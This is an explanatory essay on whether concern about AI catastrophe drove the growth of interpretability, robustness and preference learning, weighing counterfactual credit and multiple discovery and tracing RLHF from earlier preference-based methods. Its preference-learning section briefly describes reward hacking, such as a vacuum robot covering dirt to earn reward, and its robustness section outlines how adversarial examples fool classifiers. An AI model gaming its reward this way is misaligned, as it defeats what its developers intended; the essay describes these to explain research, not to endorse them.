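# Did safety concern cause the growth of interpretability, robustness and preference learning?

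## The three fields and the rival claims about their growth

Interpretability, robustness and preference learning are three fields of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model. Robustness researchers try to keep models working when the input is unusual or someone has tampered with it. Preference learning researchers train models on human judgements about which of several outputs is better. All three fields were small in the early 2010s and are large now. Some of the people who built them did so because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and both their admirers and their critics attribute much of the growth to them. Others think computer scientists would have taken up the same problems anyway.

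### What the fields study

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so it's hard to tell from them why the network gave a particular answer. Interpretability is the attempt to find out. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, gives a small example. Given the sequence ABABA, a language model can predict that B comes next. Researchers traced part of this behaviour to "induction heads". These are attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier positions in a text. Some heads locate a previous A, and others work with them to pick out the item that came after it, B. This explanation is partial because it doesn't cover how the model recognises a repeating pair or how it gets from attending to B to predicting B.

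This kind of work, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network, is called mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term in 2020 to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's answer. Saliency maps belong to explainable AI (XAI), which tries to give people reasons for a model's individual outputs. XAI grew in the 2010s out of concerns about trust, law and military use. Interpretability includes both mechanistic interpretability and XAI.

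Robustness is a model's ability to keep working on altered, unusual or hostile inputs. Hostile inputs have attracted the most attention, especially adversarial examples, which someone has altered slightly to make the model get them wrong. In the best-known case, which Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google published in 2014, a classifier correctly labelled a photograph as a panda. The researchers then shifted the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, each in the direction that increased the classifier's error, and the classifier labelled the result a gibbon, with more confidence than it had given to the panda. The usual defence is adversarial training, which *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes as synthesising misleading edge cases during training so that the model fails less often on such cases later. Much robustness research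 involves no attacker. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sorted 383 papers by the risk they addressed, and the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data.

Preference learning relies on people's ability to recognise a good result, such as a helpful answer, even when they can't write down a formula for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better. They train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the original model by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, quotes a result from InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained this way. Graders preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3, an earlier model with 175 billion. Ngo also reports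 that Beth Barnes thinks the comparison probably makes InstructGPT look better than it is, because OpenAI had trained it on graders' judgements.

### Safety as a motive

"AI safety" can mean almost any effort to make AI less harmful. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a definition about as broad, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. That would cover a more reliable pedestrian detector for cars and most of the work in the three fields, so it is too broad for a question about what caused their growth. From here on, "safety motivation" means doing or funding research because of concern that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, as distinct from concern about ordinary product reliability, security or fairness. The "safety community" is the loosely bounded group of researchers, funders and organisations who share that concern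 and know each other's work.

A paper's topic is a poor guide to the motive behind it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes a form on which researchers explain how a piece of work reduces existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. It includes a completed form for "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", the paper whose technique many people now call adversarial training. The form lists the benefit as protection against "proxy misspecification", roughly the danger that a system exploits flaws in the measure of success that its developers gave it. According to the form, the paper's way of measuring small changes to an image may turn out to be irrelevant to that danger. Even if this analysis is correct, it doesn't show why the original researchers did the work.

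Three pieces of work from the safety community provide a rough chronology. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Olah, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, listed robustness to changed conditions among its problems. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published the first RLHF paper from OpenAI. The Circuits thread, a series of posts by Olah and other OpenAI researchers, began in March 2020 and introduced the mechanistic programme.

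| Field | Early precursor | First prominent safety-motivated work | Rapid growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Saliency maps for image classifiers, 2014 | Circuits thread, 2020 | From about 2015 for explainable AI; after 2021 for mechanistic work |
| Robustness | Research on evading spam filters, mid-2000s | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | From about 2015–2016 |
| Preference learning | Agents trained on ranked behaviours, about 2011 | First OpenAI paper on RLHF, 2017 | From 2022, with InstructGPT and ChatGPT |

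The growth dates are approximate and rest on different kinds of evidence. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched bibliographic databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 and found a marked increase from 2015, with explainability contributing the most and adversarial robustness also growing strongly. They had no category for RLHF, so the date for preference learning is based on product releases, not paper counts. Even so, the order of events differs between the fields. Explainable AI was already expanding when the Circuits thread appeared, and robustness research took off at about the time of *Concrete Problems*. In preference learning, the safety-motivated paper came about five years before the boom.

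### Credit claimed and credit disowned

The best-known public claim of credit is Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and its members have put money and careers into global health, animal welfare and the risks of AI. Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the movement, published the essay in November 2023, when the movement was under attack for its part in the brief dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive. He listed several of its achievements, including that it had "developed RLHF", which he described as "widely considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT". The next entry added "other major AI safety advances", including "the foundations of AI interpretability" and RLAIF, a variant of RLHF in which an AI model replaces people as the source of judgements.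 He did not list robustness.

Alexander listed an achievement if effective altruists had either paid for it or done the work, and he admitted to grouping the movement with two neighbouring ones, the rationalists and people who expect AI to end in disaster. He explained each entry in his notes. For RLHF, he wrote that OpenAI's safety team produced the original paper, that at least two of its six authors, including Christiano, called themselves effective altruists, and that the first people to supply the feedback were volunteers Christiano had found in the rationalist and effective altruist communities. For interpretability, he recognised four members of the team at Anthropic, the AI company founded by Amodei, Olah and other former OpenAI staff. One of the four was Olah, the team's leader. Alexander could not tell whether Amodei himself was an effective altruist, which suggests that membership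 can be unclear even to a friendly observer.

A rule of this kind gives credit for taking part. It gives the same credit for a discovery nobody else was close to making as for one another laboratory would have made the following month. Alexander was answering people who said the movement had achieved nothing, and the rule is reasonable enough for that purpose, but it doesn't establish whether the same work would have happened without the movement.

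Christiano, who has the strongest personal claim to credit for RLHF, has declined much of it. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that he took up the method as a first step towards harder problems, such as supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge. In the discussion below the essay, he wrote that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He also guessed, in what he admitted was a wild guess, that all his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Oliver Habryka, replying to him there, thought the effect was far larger. Their dispute depends on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT.

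A researcher might talk down his own influence because many in the safety community regard faster AI progress as a harm, and to them a large effect needs justifying. Replying to Alexander on the Effective Altruism Forum within days of the essay's appearance, Eli Lifland called the RLHF entry "controversial in the AI safety community" and complained that the essay hardly tried to show that such achievements had done more good than harm.

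### Ordinary research, or a push towards dangerous AI

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh hold that these were ordinary research problems with literatures of their own. In November 2023 they searched two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, added papers by following citations from eleven influential ones, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers. When they mapped the terms that occurred together in titles and abstracts, they saw older engineering disciplines continuing under new conditions: control theory in research on safe reinforcement learning, reliability engineering in work on robust classifiers, and computer security in work on adversarial attacks. They assume that publications had increased since 2016 partly because companies were developing and deploying deep learning so widely. Juric and colleagues had earlier made a similar argument, attributing the growth of the stronger subfields mainly to near-term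 applications in areas such as transport and medicine, though they had not read all the papers they counted.

The review is good evidence that a large conventional literature exists. It is much weaker evidence about the safety community's share of the research, because it leaves out most preprints and the forums where that community did much of its writing. Its search terms were variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", with nothing specific to interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who belong to the older tradition of interpretability research on language, say that the newcomers often reinvented existing methods but are also responsible for the field's present popularity.

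Ngo, who worked at both Google DeepMind and OpenAI, blames alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, for doing much to advance the raw abilities of AI at three companies. At OpenAI, the RLHF papers led to InstructGPT and contributed to ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into the industry. Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's RLHF work on language models, moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant to have something to align. People involved in these projects often reasoned that somebody else would do the work if they did not. Ngo replies that, in several cases, the person most likely to do it instead was another researcher who also claimed to be worried about AI.

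Ngo criticizes the community for producing the opposite of what it said it wanted. He does not claim that the acceleration was certainly bad for the world, and says he cannot judge that. His criticism is directed at preference learning and the training of ever larger language models, not at safety research as a whole. He praises the early mechanistic interpretability work at Anthropic and has no comparable complaint about research on adversarial examples.

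Alexander and Ngo both think that safety-motivated people made a large difference to RLHF, but they disagree about whether that was good. Someone who thinks the difference was small would disagree with both.

### Existence, timing and direction

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a field would exist without the safety community, when it would have grown, and what its members would have studied.

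Words like "developed" and "foundations" raise the question of whether a field would exist at all without safety concern, and early precursors bear most directly on this question. If researchers with no thought of catastrophe were already training agents on ranked behaviours, then preference learning in some form did not need the safety community to begin. A result is overdetermined when several independent causes would each have produced it. Christiano uses this word about RLHF, saying that its adoption became more overdetermined as its commercial value rose.

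The question of timing is how much earlier a result arrived than it otherwise would have. Christiano's phrase "sooner or later" gives up the claim about existence but not the one about timing, since a method that was bound to appear could still have appeared in 2017 or in 2023. Ngo's accusation is almost entirely about timing. Part of Christiano's defence is too, because he thought that having RLHF early was valuable for starting work on its failures.

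A field's direction is easier to overlook, because counting papers would not reveal it. Interpretability could have grown to the same size with most of its researchers refining saliency maps or with most of them searching for circuits. Robustness research could likewise have stayed with spam filters and image classifiers, or turned sooner to whether a powerful system can exploit errors in its own reward. Christiano makes a claim about direction too, saying that early work on RLHF was worth doing partly because it steered developers towards a cleaner and more flexible method than the makeshift ones they might otherwise have adopted.

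## What counterfactual credit means and how it can be estimated

Counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person, motive or grant. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as the value of the world with the agent minus the value of the world without the agent. Nobody can observe the world without the agent, so any figure for credit depends on an estimate of what other people would have done.

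It's often easier to estimate when a technical result would otherwise have appeared than to estimate its value. Acceleration is how much earlier the result appeared than it otherwise would have. If a method appeared in 2017 and would otherwise have appeared in 2020, the acceleration is three years. If nobody else would ever have found it, the acceleration is unlimited, and the inventors deserve credit for the method's existence as well as its timing.

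### When an early invention speeds up adoption

A method can exist for years before anyone uses it. A company will adopt something like RLHF only when the method is ready, its models are good enough to benefit, and someone wants the resulting product. Adoption therefore happens at the latest of three dates:

adoption date = max(method ready, models good enough, product wanted)

Suppose safety-motivated researchers have a method ready in year 5, and without them other people would have had it ready in year 8. The method is three years early. The table shows how much earlier people adopt it under three invented sets of conditions.

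| Models good enough | Product wanted | Adoption with the early method | Adoption without it | Acceleration of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 years |
| Year 7 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | 1 year |
| Year 7 | Year 9 | Year 9 | Year 9 | None |

If good enough models and customers already exist, developing the method in year 5 instead of year 8 brings adoption forward by three years. If the models become good enough only in year 7, the method goes unused for two years and adoption comes only one year earlier. If customers appear only in year 9, adoption happens that year in either case.

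The transistor is an extreme example of a method that came too early to matter. Julius Lilienfeld patented the basic idea in 1926. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) explains that the materials of the time were almost certainly not good enough to build a working one, and that Bell Labs found the patent only when filing its own in 1948.

Christiano applied similar reasoning to RLHF. In the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that his team had worked on the method before it was commercially important, and that it "would have got done later when it mattered". This suggests that when other people would have had the method ready depends on the other two dates, because good models and eager customers would have prompted them to start. If they would then have needed a year, already having the method brings adoption forward by that year, whether its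 inventors finished it three years or ten years before it was needed.

The delay could also be much longer than a year. The scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, a forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Potter takes this example from the historian Joan Bromberg in an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily.

One weakness of the model is that an early method can also change the other two dates. Habryka, for example, argued that RLHF made ChatGPT a success and that this success drew money into the industry, which would then produce better models sooner. If he is right, the effect on later AI progress could be larger than the change in one adoption date suggests.

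Early work on RLHF might bring forward both its adoption and research on its failures. Christiano valued the early start on that research, but he conceded that most of the follow-up methods did not work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only afterwards, so researchers could have waited. He had expected some of them to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

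### Why individual credit does not add up

Credit is harder to assign when several people contribute. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus at roughly the same time. The invention was overdetermined, meaning that mathematicians would have had calculus from either man if the other had never lived. Each therefore gets zero counterfactual credit for something of enormous value.

The opposite happens when every contributor is necessary. Sempere imagines two donors, Alice and Bob, who each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. The project fails if either donor withdraws, so each can claim all 15 units, and together they claim 30.

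This problem came up when Christiano and Habryka argued about how much credit ChatGPT deserved for investment in AI. Christiano objected that if Habryka gave similarly generous credit to OpenAI's existence, the decisions of Google's leaders and the surprising effectiveness of the underlying technology, the effects would add up to far more than the variation to be explained. Another participant replied that this can happen without any mistake, because if two co-founders would not have started a company without each other, each is responsible for the whole of it.

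According to another comment in the thread, the variances of independent causes add up, rather than their typical effects. A variance is the square of a typical effect, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². An implausibly large total is therefore a reason to check the individual estimates, but it doesn't prove that any of them is wrong.

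The Shapley value, which comes from the mathematical theory of cooperation, divides credit so that the shares add up to the total. To calculate it, we list every order in which the contributors could join one at a time, and note how much the total rises when each one joins. A contributor's share is its average increase across all the orders. With two contributors, A and B, there are only two orders. In this example, the result is worth 1.

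| | Either cause is sufficient | Both causes are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A joins, then B | A adds 1, B adds 0 | A adds 0, B adds 1 |
| B joins, then A | B adds 1, A adds 0 | B adds 0, A adds 1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |
| Counterfactual credit of each | 0 | 1 |

Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus, and Alice and Bob each get 7.5 units. Shares are unequal in another of Sempere's examples, where an organisation has a post worth 100 units and two equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organisation's counterfactual credit is 100 because the post can't exist without it, while each applicant's is zero because the other could fill the post. The Shapley values are about 67 for the organisation and 17 for each applicant. If a company had a large language model and either of two research groups could have supplied the training method, the three would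 divide the credit in the same proportions.

Sempere argues for the Shapley value on the grounds that it follows from a few simple requirements. The shares must add up to the total, equivalent contributors must get equal shares, someone who never makes a difference must get nothing, and nobody can gain by arriving last and treating everyone else's work as given. He also argues that it leads to better decisions. Suppose Alice and Bob produce 15 units of good together, but each could have produced 10 alone with their $1,000. They would have done more good separately, yet counterfactual credit makes the joint project look better to each of them because it credits each with all 15 units, whereas the Shapley value credits each with only 7.5. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, calls the Shapley value "indisputably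 correct" where people are cooperating.

Others on the forum disputed it. Suppose that Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can now add 15 units by joining him or 10 by giving elsewhere. If she valued joining at her Shapley value of 7.5, she would give elsewhere and add less. Defenders of the Shapley value answer that Bob's payment is already settled, so the calculation should include only Alice. She then gets the full 15 units, the same as her counterfactual credit. That answer works, but it requires deciding which actions to treat as settled before calculating anything.

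The result also depends on who counts as a single contributor. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates people and a small charity whose reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, although nobody has done anything differently. One could likewise count the safety community as one contributor or several hundred.

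The Shapley value has a more basic problem for historical questions, as the table shows. Two causes get the same Shapley values whether each is sufficient on its own or both are necessary, but removing one changes nothing in the first case and eliminates the result in the second. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide praise, but simple subtraction is the right way to estimate whether a field would have grown without the safety community, provided it is clear what to subtract.

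### How often someone else makes the same discovery

Much of the case that someone else would have done the work rests on the history of multiple discovery, in which people independently arrive at the same idea. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made at about the same time, and argues that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions are in place. The sociologist Robert Merton collected more than 260 cases. In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that singletons, the discoveries made only once, are the ones that need a special explanation.

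Lists of this kind leave out discoveries made only once, so they prove that multiple discovery is possible but can't be used to work out how common it is. Clancy makes this point in *How common is independent discovery?*, which reviews studies that counted both single and multiple discoveries. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Assuming that people were on average halfway through their projects, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of protein structures, which researchers deposit confidentially in a shared database before publishing, found that separate teams had worked on the same structure in 2.9% of cases. For American patents the figure was only about 0.02%.

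Clancy then asks what would have happened if the discoverer had dropped the project. If somebody else has a probability p of making the discovery in a given year, the probability that nobody makes it in 20 years is (1 − p)²⁰. For p between 2% and 3%, this is between 54% and 67%, so a typical paper would more likely than not stay unwritten for 20 years.

Important ideas attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of structures had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance that someone else makes the discovery rises to 10%, Clancy's illustrative figure, the chance of a 20-year gap falls to 12%. The average wait for another discoverer would still be ten years, so a person can make an idea arrive much earlier even if someone else would almost certainly have found it eventually.

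These calculations assume that p stays the same from year to year, which Clancy admits may be wrong. p probably rises sharply for a method with commercial uses once companies have a reason to look for it. Actual rediscoveries are also hard to count, because people who learn that a problem has been solved usually stop working on it.

Potter found much higher rates by looking only at famous inventions. He took about 190 from a Wikipedia timeline, all made between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had described a workable version or made a serious attempt, and 72 had several successes or near-successes. Potter had to judge which efforts were independent. The sample also consists of inventions that turned out to matter, so it is better evidence about major techniques than about ordinary papers.

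Clancy thinks the fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only later, since few people work on them at the time. Potter doubts this is much of a danger. His list includes some inventions of that type, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate is still high. However, he did not calculate a separate rate for them, and he calls the evidence weak.

A reasonable default is to assume that someone else would have found any major method whose value was plain to many capable people, probably within years rather than decades. This assumption is much weaker for an idea that most experts thought unpromising, and for the particular form that a method took. It can also fail when a field is very small. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions".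 Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. Merton also wrote that the solution to a problem might become anything but inevitable, at least for a while, if funders cut the number of grants for it to one or a few.

### How much to remove

A claim about what would have happened without safety concern can be about removing one researcher, one grant, one way of describing the work, or the concern itself. Each removal gives a different answer, so people who seem to disagree about history may only be imagining different removals.

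A counterfactual that removes one researcher leaves that person's colleagues in place. Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was not persuaded, because he thought Schulman was also motivated by safety. He also refused to count Anthropic as an independent adopter of RLHF, since many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Schulman is a good replacement when estimating Christiano's individual effect, but if Habryka is right about Schulman's motives, estimating the safety community's effect means removing Schulman too.

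The effect of removing a group can't be found by adding up its members' individual effects. Sempere illustrates this with ten people who each release a copy of a harmful AI model, where the first release does all the damage. The damage would still happen without any one of them, so none is counterfactually responsible for it, but it wouldn't happen without all ten. Similarly, a useful method might have been developed without any particular safety-motivated researcher, because another would have done the work, but not without the whole group.

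Judging a grant requires asking what other funders would have done without it. Additionality is the share of funded work that would not have happened without the grant. Sempere gives the example of a charity that spends $1 million on mosquito nets. If the charity had not paid, a government agency would have spent $500,000 on the same nets. Because the charity did pay, the agency spends that money on something half as valuable. The charity's credit is the $1 million of nets, minus the $500,000 of nets the agency would have bought, plus $250,000 for the good the agency does elsewhere, which comes to $750,000. The same calculation applies to a grant for research on adversarial examples that a government science agency or a technology company might otherwise have funded.

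A framing is a way of describing research, such as calling it "safety" or "mechanistic". We can estimate its effect by asking whether the same people with the same money would have produced the same papers if they had called the work something else. If so, the framing only relabelled the work and deserves no credit. But a framing can also attract students and funders or suggest what to study next. If Saphra and Wiegreffe are right that newcomers made interpretability popular, the framing deserves some credit even where the methods were old.

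Removing safety concern entirely is the largest change and the hardest to estimate, because it removes organisations as well as papers and frees talented people to do something else. A few rough comparisons come from periods when war or politics cut one scientific community off from another. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. In the study that Clancy describes, the titles of papers from the two sides also grew less alike each year, as the two communities drifted towards different topics instead of making the same discoveries in parallel.

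The Cold War had a similar effect on mathematics. The Soviet mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold built up subfields in which Americans did far less work than the size of their profession would suggest. After the Iron Curtain fell, Persi Diaconis of Harvard asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet the end of this isolation did not greatly change the total number of mathematics papers or the citations to them. These cases suggest that losing a community affects a field's direction more than its size. The comparison with the safety community is loose, because national communities of scientists are large and broad, while the safety community was small and its members worked alongside other machine learning researchers.

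### Priority, money, citations and testimony

Priority, the record of who published what first, is the best evidence on whether a field could exist without safety concern. If someone with no such concern published the central idea earlier, the idea did not depend on it. Priority is much weaker evidence about growth. Merton pointed out that scientists often overlook a published discovery until somebody makes it again, so the repeat can still be useful. Similar results that appear close together in time also may not be independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Potter notes that Hancock apparently began only after taking apart a sample of Goodyear's product.

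Funding records can rule out some causes because they are dated. A grant awarded after a field took off can't have caused the take-off. An earlier grant might have, but the record doesn't show whether the researchers would have found the money elsewhere. Estimating that requires some kind of comparison, such as looking at what happened to similar applicants whom the funder turned down.

Citations can show whether later researchers in a field drew on the safety community's papers or on older ones, but not what those researchers would have read if the safety papers had never appeared. Citations also partly reflect reputation. Merton argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science* that the way scientists receive credit affects which ideas and findings circulate.

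Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, used citations to identify multiple discoveries. They relied on the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the older work it was based on. Among 12,564 heavily cited papers with high scores, they treated those that had displaced the same older paper as multiple discoveries. They concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable, and that funding and institutions shape how and when they happen. However, two papers can displace the same older paper years apart, and the later one may have learned from the earlier, so their count does not isolate independent discoveries.

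The disruption index is fragile. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that it can hide simultaneous breakthroughs, which are the cases that matter here. Suppose two papers announce the same breakthrough and every later paper cites both. If one of the pair also cites the other, the index counts the cited paper as older work that people still depend on. That single citation can move the citing paper's score from 1, the maximum, to −1, the minimum. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects every version of the index meant to identify breakthroughs from citation patterns.

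Testimony is often the only direct evidence of motive, since papers and payment records need not state why someone did the work. It is less reliable as evidence of influence, because scientists often care about who gets credit. Merton found that when a biography describes a scientist as having no interest in priority, a priority dispute often appears a few pages later. Harvey Cushing described the surgeon William Halsted as indifferent to priority, but about twenty pages later the same book prints a letter in which Halsted says he anticipated all of a rival's work on anaesthesia by five or six years. Proposals and emails that safety researchers wrote before anyone knew which methods would succeed are therefore better evidence than what they said after ChatGPT.

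## Preference learning: from ranked behaviours to language models

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The rule the agent uses to choose its actions is called its policy. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But if a robot has to hand people bottles comfortably, somebody has to invent a reward, and a small change in that reward can produce very different behaviour. Researchers in Texas, Paris, Oregon and Darmstadt were using human judgements, or simulations of them, to avoid this problem years before Christiano wrote his first post on the idea in 2015.

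### Agents trained on approval and rankings

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a system in which a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button. The agent learns from these signals to estimate how much approval each action will earn in a given situation, then takes the action with the highest estimate. People without programming skills could train agents this way. In tests on Tetris and on driving an underpowered car up a hill, these agents reached a good policy faster than agents learning alone.

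Knox and Stone designed TAMER so that agents could learn with less trial and error and lay people could train them. One of their examples was a self-driving car, which should not have to learn by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians. This is a safety concern, though not one about catastrophe. TAMER also works differently from RLHF. The trainer scores behaviour instead of comparing two examples of it, and the agent seeks immediate approval instead of the largest total reward over time. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer would already have considered an action's later effects when scoring it.

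*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) introduced rankings. A robot demonstrates a policy, and an expert ranks the demonstration against earlier ones. The expert needs to be able to tell which attempt came closer, but doesn't need to know how to do the task. The program then fits a score to the ranking, using a weighted sum of the fractions of time the robot spends in different sensor and motor states. It looks for a new policy that combines a high score with some novelty, and the cycle repeats.

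Akrour and his co-authors designed their method for swarms of small robots. Simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation, and individual robots differ because of manufacturing tolerances, so the researchers wanted a method that worked without a simulator. They tested it on a robot finding its way through a maze and on two robots that had to synchronise their movements. They thought a practical method should need between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings.

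Also in 2011, a German group set out to combine preference learning with reinforcement learning in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, which Fürnkranz, Park and colleagues expanded into a journal article the following year. Their program simulates the outcome of each available action and learns to rank the actions by the results. The stated motive was to let agents learn from more types of feedback.

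*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used comparisons of short clips, as OpenAI's work later did. Wilson and colleagues argued that an expert who cannot demonstrate how a complicated robot should move may still recognise the right movement. Their agent presents two short runs from the same starting point, and the expert picks the better one. For a simulated bicycle, each run lasted a few seconds. In their experiments, however, the expert was a program that compared the runs with those of a policy the researchers had designed by hand. They pointed out that the German method did not involve an expert at all, because it derived its preferences from a reward that was already known.

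By 2013 the field had enough work for Wirth and Fürnkranz to publish a preliminary survey, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In 2016, *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, by Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, described a method with the same overall structure as OpenAI's. The method estimated a reward from comparisons between trajectories, which are records of an agent's successive situations and actions. It then used that reward in a reinforcement learning algorithm that needed no model of the environment. Wirth and his colleagues wanted to spare experts from tuning rewards by hand.

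*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) is the fullest account of this older tradition. It gives several reasons why numerical rewards are hard to design. In a simulated cancer treatment, for instance, the patient's death should carry an infinite penalty, but standard algorithms can't handle one, so the programmer has to pick an arbitrary number. Another difficulty is reward hacking, in which an agent collects the reward without doing the task. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera detects no dirt might cover the dirt up. The survey cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for this problem, so researchers in the older tradition were by then reading the safety community's work as well as supplying ideas to it.

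The survey also describes how limited the methods were. Most researchers had tested them on small standard exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart, where 5 to 40 preferences were typically enough to find the best policy. One group had taught a real robot arm to pass a bottle to people who were sitting, walking or running. Another had extracted 2.12 million preferences from annotated chess games, but their program still relied on 15 hand-chosen features of the position. Wirth and colleagues recommended borrowing from deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, to handle harder tasks. They submitted the survey in December 2016 but revised it in November 2017, after OpenAI's paper came out, so that paper may have influenced the recommendation.

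### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

In 2017, six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Leike, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper from which RLHF for language models descends. They gave two reasons for the work. The first was practical, since agents that could learn goals nobody knows how to write down would be useful in many more places. The second was that an agent may maximise the reward it has without doing what people want. They linked the second reason to "recent concerns about misalignment", citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *Concrete Problems*.

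Christiano himself was clearly motivated by concern about safety. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, he guessed that failure to align AI with human intentions makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

The method has four steps, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts according to its current policy, and the program records what happens.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips from the recording, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the program discards the pair.
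3. The program trains the reward model to predict these choices.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it earns more of the predicted reward.

The reward model gives a number for each moment in a clip. Let R(A) be the sum of these numbers over clip A, and R(B) the sum over clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

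This is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other.

Training the reward model means finding weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is

loss = −Σ [μ(A) ln P(A over B) + μ(B) ln P(B over A)]

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. If the person called the clips equal, both are ½.

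Suppose a robot is learning to do a backflip. The reward model gives three moments in clip A the values 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, which total 2, and gives those in clip B the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which total 1. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. If the person chooses A, the comparison adds −ln 0.73, about 0.31, to the loss. If the person chooses B, it adds −ln 0.27, about 1.31, because the predicted probability of that choice was only 27%.

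If the person chose A, training raises the values in A and lowers those in B. If the totals move to 2.2 and 0.8, the predicted probability of A rises to 80% and the loss on this comparison falls to 0.22. After many comparisons, the model can give sensible values to clips nobody has judged, so a few hundred choices can guide an agent through millions of steps.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the basic formula to assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This lowers the 73% in the example to about 71%. They also averaged several reward models, each fitted to a different sample of the comparisons, and asked people about the pairs of clips on which these models disagreed most. This way of choosing pairs was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking them at random.

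They trained the policy with existing algorithms, mostly at their usual settings. The only complication was that the reward kept changing as new comparisons came in, so they chose algorithms that handle such changes well. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed average and spread, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding the same amount to the reward at every moment of two equally long clips leaves the predicted choice unchanged.

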